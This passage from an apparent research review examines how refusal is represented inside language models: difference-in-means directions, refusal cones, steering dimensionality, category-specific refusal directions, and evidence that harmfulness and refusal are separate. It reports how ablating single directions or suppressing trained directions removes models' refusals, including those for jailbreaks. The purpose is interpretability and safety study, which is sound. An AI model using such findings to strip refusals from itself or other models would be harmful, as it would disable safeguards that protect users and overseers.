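The two sets of features also took effect at different depths, which Khindkar and Povarova consider evidence for separate circuits. But this could equally happen with two detectors that feed one refusal stage. Ablating the harmfulness features at layer 31 also made the model more compliant with questions about itself, which fits a shared late stage. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that this layer produces the language of refusal. They used only 10 to 20 requests of each kind for these ablations, so the evidence for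 either interpretation is weak.

### Backups or jointly needed parts

Another argument, also based on reasoning and not a reported finding, is that a model with two complete refusal mechanisms would keep refusing until researchers disabled both through ablation.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe real cases of such redundancy. Some networks have attention heads that become active only when researchers disable the head that normally performs the task. The compensation is usually incomplete. In one study they cite, the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so disabling the main component had a much smaller but still visible effect.

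Refusal doesn't fit this pattern well. Ablating DIM alone removes most refusals, even though the RepInd directions, by definition, stay as strongly expressed as before. They therefore can't be working backups for most of these requests. Likewise, DIM can't be a working backup for the requests that get through when a RepInd direction is ablated, since it is still present but isn't enough to make the model refuse them.

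If ablating either direction alone stops the model from refusing a request, refusing that request seems to require both directions. But refusal can't require both in every case, because Wollschläger and colleagues report that adding a single RepInd direction can induce it. A sum with a threshold fits both observations, as in the small invented model that refused when two entries added up to more than 3.

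The model could also have several mechanisms, each essential for the requests it handles. The first RepInd direction stops only a minority of refusals, and different directions may matter for different requests. To find out, researchers would again have to compare results request by request.

### Many orthogonal vectors with one effect

A 2024 experiment gives an extreme example of orthogonal vectors with the same effect. A researcher began with a vector that made Qwen 1.5 1.8B, a small chat model, respond in code when added at layer 8. He then searched for new vectors that would produce nearly the same activations at layer 16, requiring each to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of them made the model write code.

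The model probably doesn't have 800 separate mechanisms for writing code. The original vector had length 7, while the new ones had a length of about 20 and stopped working when shortened to 7. This suggests that each new vector has only a small component along some underlying direction d. The squared cosine similarities of orthogonal vectors with d sum to at most 1. If 800 vectors share this total equally, each has a cosine similarity of 1/√800, or about 0.035. At length 20, each then has a projection of about 0.7 onto d. The original vector, at length 7, would have the same projection with a cosine similarity of 0.1.

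Averages of 20 such vectors at first failed to produce code because they were too short. Averaging 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length 20/√20, about 4.5. When he scaled the averages back up, they produced code, so the initial failure does not count against this explanation.

A follow-up check found that different code vectors led to very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. The search was designed to find vectors with similar effects, so this result mainly confirms that it worked. Another check is more informative because it used two orthogonal vectors from a search that was not designed to find similar effects. Each vector stopped a model from refusing. The changes they caused in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.52 across all tokens and 0.87 at the end of the prompt, compared with an average of 0.25 for pairs of vectors from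 that search.

Orthogonal vectors don't work equally well for every behaviour. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes an attempt to train three mutually orthogonal vectors to improve a model's reasoning, but accuracy fell with each additional vector.

All these experiments added vectors to the activations, and ablation would give a very different result. If 800 orthogonal directions contribute equally to one readout, ablating one removes only 1/800 of the total. So the code vectors don't explain why ablating a single RepInd direction has a noticeable effect on refusal. The convergence in later layers is more relevant, because paths that merge after an addition may also merge in a normal run.

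### How far non-identifiability applies

Venkatesh and Kurapath show that adding v and adding v + v₀ have the same effect if the matrix J sends v₀ to zero, a result they call non-identifiability. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, they used Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, to measure how much difference a random orthogonal vector v⊥ made. The mean d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their 0.2 cutoff for a negligible effect. With 50 other random vectors per trait, the means ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, so some exceeded the cutoff. On one set of test prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

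These results support the proof less strongly than they appear to. Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured how far each vector moved the model's raw scores for the next token. Adding v⊥ moved them 54 to 84 per cent as far as adding v did in Llama, and 85 to 105 per cent as far in Qwen. A vector with Jv₀ = 0 would not have moved them at all. The random vectors evidently changed the output, but not in a way that consistently affected the trait.

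Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated that 86 to 94 per cent of the dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output. They based this estimate on how little the activations vary along those dimensions over 200 prompts. Later layers might still respond if an experimenter pushed the activations along those dimensions, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the link with J.

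For ablation, a short calculation shows how far v and v + v₀ can differ. Let v have length 1, and let v₀ have length t, be orthogonal to v and satisfy Jv₀ = 0. To ablate v + v₀, one must first scale it to length one. If the activation x has no component along v₀, the ablation changes the output by

−(v·x) Jv / (1 + t²)

whereas ablating v changes it by −(v·x) Jv. With t = 1, the effect is half as large, and with t = 3 it is a tenth. Vectors that are interchangeable under addition can thus differ greatly under ablation. Non-identifiability is therefore a serious problem for conclusions drawn from adding refusal directions, but much less so for the RepInd results, which rest mainly on ablation.

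## How many directions later experiments needed

The dimension of a refusal cone measures how large a set of working directions can be, but controlling refusal may take only a few of those directions. For example, the cone can have several dimensions in the invented model with a single readout w·x, but ablating w alone stops the refusals.

### Safety refusals and refusals on instruction

Wang and colleagues call the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour its steering dimensionality. Let S(k) be the share of test responses that researchers steer successfully with k directions. The steering dimensionality is t if

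S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Control must improve or stay the same up to t directions and then level off, both when researchers add the directions and when they ablate them. A response counts as a success only if it is coherent, so a model that produces nonsense isn't counted as having stopped refusing.

They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For safety refusals, they formed 200 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request, and took the difference between the last-token activations in each pair. They summarised the difference vectors in three ways. K-means sorts the vectors into k clusters and returns the centre of each, so with k = 1 it gives the DIM vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) returns the k axes along which the vectors are largest. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting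 the mean difference from every vector.

One direction was enough in both models, and further directions added little. Ablating it suppressed refusals of harmful requests even when the prompt also told the model to refuse them. K-means, SVD and PCA all gave effective control in Qwen, but only K-means and SVD did in Llama. PCA's failure in Llama is unsurprising because PCA subtracts the mean difference, which is the DIM vector, and leaves only how the pairs differ from one another. Its success in Qwen suggests that directions other than DIM can control refusal, though a PCA direction may still resemble DIM if some pairs differ more along DIM than others.

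Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to safety, using an instruction that tells the model to decline every request. They again used 200 pairs, each containing a refusal and a helpful answer to the same harmless question, and recorded the activations at the end of the answer. Even five directions failed to control these refusals. In Llama, adding directions became more effective as their number rose to about three, then levelled off, while ablation had little effect. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but made many responses incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general contexts has a much richer geometry than safety refusal.

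A simpler explanation for the Llama result is that the experiment used the wrong directions. Ablating these five directions also failed to stop refusals of ordinary harmful requests, even though ablating one direction from the safety pairs had stopped them. The five therefore missed a direction that is known to work. Activations at the end of a finished refusal may reflect what the model has just written more than what made it refuse. If so, the result is weak evidence about how many directions the behaviour needs.

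Another of their tests avoids this problem. When they ablated the safety directions, the models stopped making safety refusals but still refused when instructed to. The two kinds of refusal must therefore differ in what they depend on. The models may follow an order to refuse as they would any other order, without first detecting harm. The finding that refusal is one-dimensional thus holds for safety refusals and not for refusal in general.

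### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities or that treat them as human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven such categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The researchers computed one DIM direction per category from 32 requests that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

In Gemma, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity was highest for hate speech and crime, at 0.92, and lowest for incomplete requests and requests that only look dangerous, at −0.06. New samples from the same category gave directions with an average similarity above 0.95, so the differences between categories are not sampling noise.

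Adding almost any of these directions at high strength made the models refuse nearly every request, harmful or harmless. The researchers describe this as a single control knob with the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. But when both refusal rates are close to 100 per cent, they can't distinguish one direction from another. At a lower strength in Gemma, the crime direction made the model refuse all harmful and all harmless requests, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 94 per cent of the harmful and 47 per cent of the harmless ones. The researchers acknowledge that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strengths. Their experiment shows that many directions can induce refusal, but not that all are equally selective.

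The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. With the direction from requests that treat the model as human, Gemma cited its own nature or limits in every refusal in a sample of 25 prompts. With the direction from general harmful requests, it always cited safety or ethics. The link was weaker in Llama and Qwen, which most often cited safety with either direction.

To explain why such different directions have similar effects, the researchers used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 components, called latents, each of which has its own direction in the residual stream. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. In each of three layers of Gemma, between 878 and 893 latents were among the top 1,000 for all eleven categories. The researchers conclude that the categories share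 a core of refusal features and add others for particular styles and subjects.

The count may exaggerate the size of this core. Only a small share of latents is usually active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 could include many that were never active in either group. These would tie at zero, and the same ones could fill every list. A smaller test is more convincing because adding a direction built from ten of a category's top latents also induced refusal, while random latents had a much weaker effect.

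*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with tighter controls. The researchers matched the prompts so that differences in content could not explain differences in refusal. They found that refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals due to safety share a commitment to refuse, which the model then makes specific to one of the two reasons.

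### What ablating the category directions showed

The main text of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that ablating single-category directions transferred poorly, while ablating a mixed direction broadly suppressed refusal. It describes the mixed direction as a "round-robin" sample from all eleven categories and reports that ablating it turned 69.5 to 87.1 per cent of refusals into other responses. The appendix attributes those figures to different directions. The table gives the percentages from the appendix.

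| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single categories, lowest to highest | 0.9–91.8 | 14.1–39.8 | 0–14.1 |
| Round-robin sample, mean of five runs | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Short questions with clear refusals, mean of five runs | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| Short questions with clear refusals, best run | 63.4 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| 32 selected requests from one dataset | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

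The 87.1 per cent for Qwen comes from a direction based on a single dataset, WildGuardMix. The figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five runs with short questions that the model had clearly refused. Actual round-robin directions averaged less than 50 per cent in all three models, so mixing categories is not enough to produce a direction that works broadly. Llama was tested on requests that a Qwen model had refused, so Llama may not have refused some of them to begin with.

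The choice of requests seems to matter more than the number of categories. The selected requests from WildGuardMix gave a direction that stopped 75.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals, while the category direction from the same dataset stopped only 1.8 per cent. Gemma's directions for incomplete requests and for professional advice stopped none, even on test requests from their own categories. Poor transfer between categories therefore doesn't fully explain their failure, which is weak evidence that each category has its own mechanism.

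A separate test that ablated one effective safety direction is more informative. Afterwards, the three models refused at most 11 per cent of the requests about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics. They still refused between 11 and 49 per cent of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. The researchers infer that these refusals depend on additional components. That is plausible, but some of the responses may not be refusals in the same sense. A model asked to transcribe a recording it never received can only point this out or invent a transcript, whether or not its refusal direction is ablated.

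### Harmfulness and refusal are different variables

Even for safety refusals, a working direction may represent either the reason for refusing or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by including harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

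At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for refused harmful requests, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered, so the activations grouped by behaviour. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that the later token may also represent harmfulness and that the model may have misjudged the harmful requests it answered. Ruling out this explanation required an intervention.

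In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions taken from these two tokens had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusal rates could not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and required the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

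This is strong evidence that the directions have different roles, because they push the same answer in opposite ways. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm intact. In slides by Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changes the model's answer from the correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction seems to favour negative words, so a "No" is little evidence of the model's judgement. A reader of a forum post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" is not declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may act shallowly, by bringing out words that express refusal.

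These results change what a DIM direction can be said to represent. Write μ for the mean activation of a group. The usual DIM vector compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, and it splits exactly into two parts:

μ(refused, harmful) − μ(answered, harmless) = [μ(refused, harmful) − μ(answered, harmful)] + [μ(answered, harmful) − μ(answered, harmless)]

The first bracket compares requests that are all harmful, so it isolates refusal. The second compares requests that the model answered, so it isolates harmfulness. A DIM vector contains both, in proportions that depend on the layer and token. Arditi and colleagues took their vector from the tokens after the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal.

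Gemma 2 9B fits this picture less well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports several such contrasts near the end of the prompt. The DIM direction had a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the direction separating refused from answered harmful requests, but only about 0.10 with the direction separating refused from answered harmless requests. A pure refusal direction would match both. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, since it would lower a perfect match only to about 0.84. Either Gemma's DIM direction still contains a good deal of harmfulness at that position, or Gemma refuses harmless requests differently from harmful ones.

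*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examines that second possibility in Llama 3.1 8B. It separates the task from the text it applies to, across five tasks including translation and sentiment analysis. Refusing to write a hacking guide is correct, but refusing to classify the sentiment of a sentence about killing is over-refusal, because the task is legitimate and only the sentence is sensitive. A DIM direction computed from ordinary harmful and harmless requests can't separate these cases, because harmful wording and harmful tasks nearly always occur together in those requests.

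Harmfulness and refusal also have different directions in newer models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS-20B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that, in a multilingual model, the harm signal is strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing into the late layers. Their similarity was at most 0.10 at every layer. As with other orthogonal directions, harmfulness could still be an earlier step of the same mechanism, which would explain why adding either direction makes a model refuse.

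### Directions learned in safety training

Pan et al. trained Llama 3.1 8B, which already refused many harmful requests, to also refuse jailbreaks, prompts written to get past refusal. They then fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it and extracted the orthogonal directions along which training had changed the activations most.

In the first ten layers, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the change from ordinary fine-tuning. The number of directions needed rose to a peak around layer 20. Suppressing the dominant direction from layer 25 removed the trained model's ability to refuse. Suppressing one of the smaller directions from layer 14 stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks but left its other refusals intact. This selective effect is better evidence than a cone that refusal has specialised parts, because it shows that different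 directions matter for different requests.

The smaller directions don't seem to affect refusal only through the dominant one. When Pan et al. suppressed most of them, the model refused less, even though its activations moved further from those of harmless requests along the dominant direction. If refusal depended only on passing a threshold along that direction, this shift would not have reduced it. Their count is also narrower than a count of all the directions that can steer refusal. It includes only what one round of training changed, so it leaves out abilities the model already had, which may include recognising harmful content.

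### Refusal in models that reason first

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tests models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using 100 harmful instructions that they normally refuse. The researchers changed the activations while keeping the original reasoning, removing it or letting the model write it again. Keeping the original reasoning partly counteracted the change, whereas newly written reasoning could shift to fit the changed activations. Reasoning written during the intervention also influenced the answer after the intervention ended. The researchers conclude that the activations and the written reasoning jointly determine refusal.

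Winninger's results also suggest that one direction may not be enough in some newer models. Yet *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that ablating one direction removed most refusals in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B. These results may conflict partly because of how they were measured, since a response without a refusal can still fail to answer the request. It probably also matters whether the model writes its reasoning during the intervention. A direct comparison would have to keep both the measure and the use of written reasoning the same.

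### Which disagreements are real

The studies differ in models, kinds of refusal, interventions and measures, as the table shows.

| Study | Models | Refusals tested | Intervention | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 3B | Harmful requests; orders to refuse everything | Addition and ablation of one to five directions | Coherent responses with or without a refusal | One direction for harmful requests; five not enough for orders |
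| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 7B | Eleven categories | Addition and ablation of single directions | Refusal and over-refusal rates | Many directions induce refusal; one safety direction does not remove every kind |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2 | Harmful and harmless requests | Addition | Refusal phrases; answers about harm | Two directions with different roles |
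| Pan et al. | Llama 3.1 8B after further training | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Suppression of learned directions | Refusal rate | One dominant direction and several specialised ones |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | Reasoning models | Harmful requests | Changed activations, with and without the original reasoning | Refusal score | Activations and reasoning both matter |

Several apparent conflicts come from definitions. Wollschläger and colleagues' cones of up to five dimensions are compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that one direction is enough, since there can be many directions that each work alone. The single control knob in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* is also compatible with the failure of five directions on refusal by instruction, because the knob refers to the effect of adding a direction, while much of that failure occurred under ablation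 and with a different kind of refusal.

Results conflict on how easy it is to find a direction whose ablation stops safety refusals. Wang and colleagues succeeded with a DIM direction in Llama 3.1 8B, but in the closely related Llama 3 8B, none of the eleven category directions stopped more than 40 per cent of refusals. The Llama 3 8B experiment used the same layer and token for every category, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched all layers and several tokens for the best candidate. Repeating that search for each category would show whether the directions are inherently weak or came from a poorly chosen layer or token.

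Models may also differ in what makes them refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares four models and finds that refusal tracks harmfulness in two of them, although an intervention confirmed this only in OLMo. Refusal in a third model depended on moral content more broadly, and the fourth gave no clear result. If models do differ this way, how well a direction that represents harmfulness can control refusal would depend on the model.

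All of this evidence comes from open models, because researchers need access to the activations. Most of these models have between 3 and 9 billion parameters. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* tested models with up to 72 billion, but researchers have not repeated the comparisons between kinds of refusal at that size. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, whose richer or more redundant circuits might separate directions that act together in smaller models.
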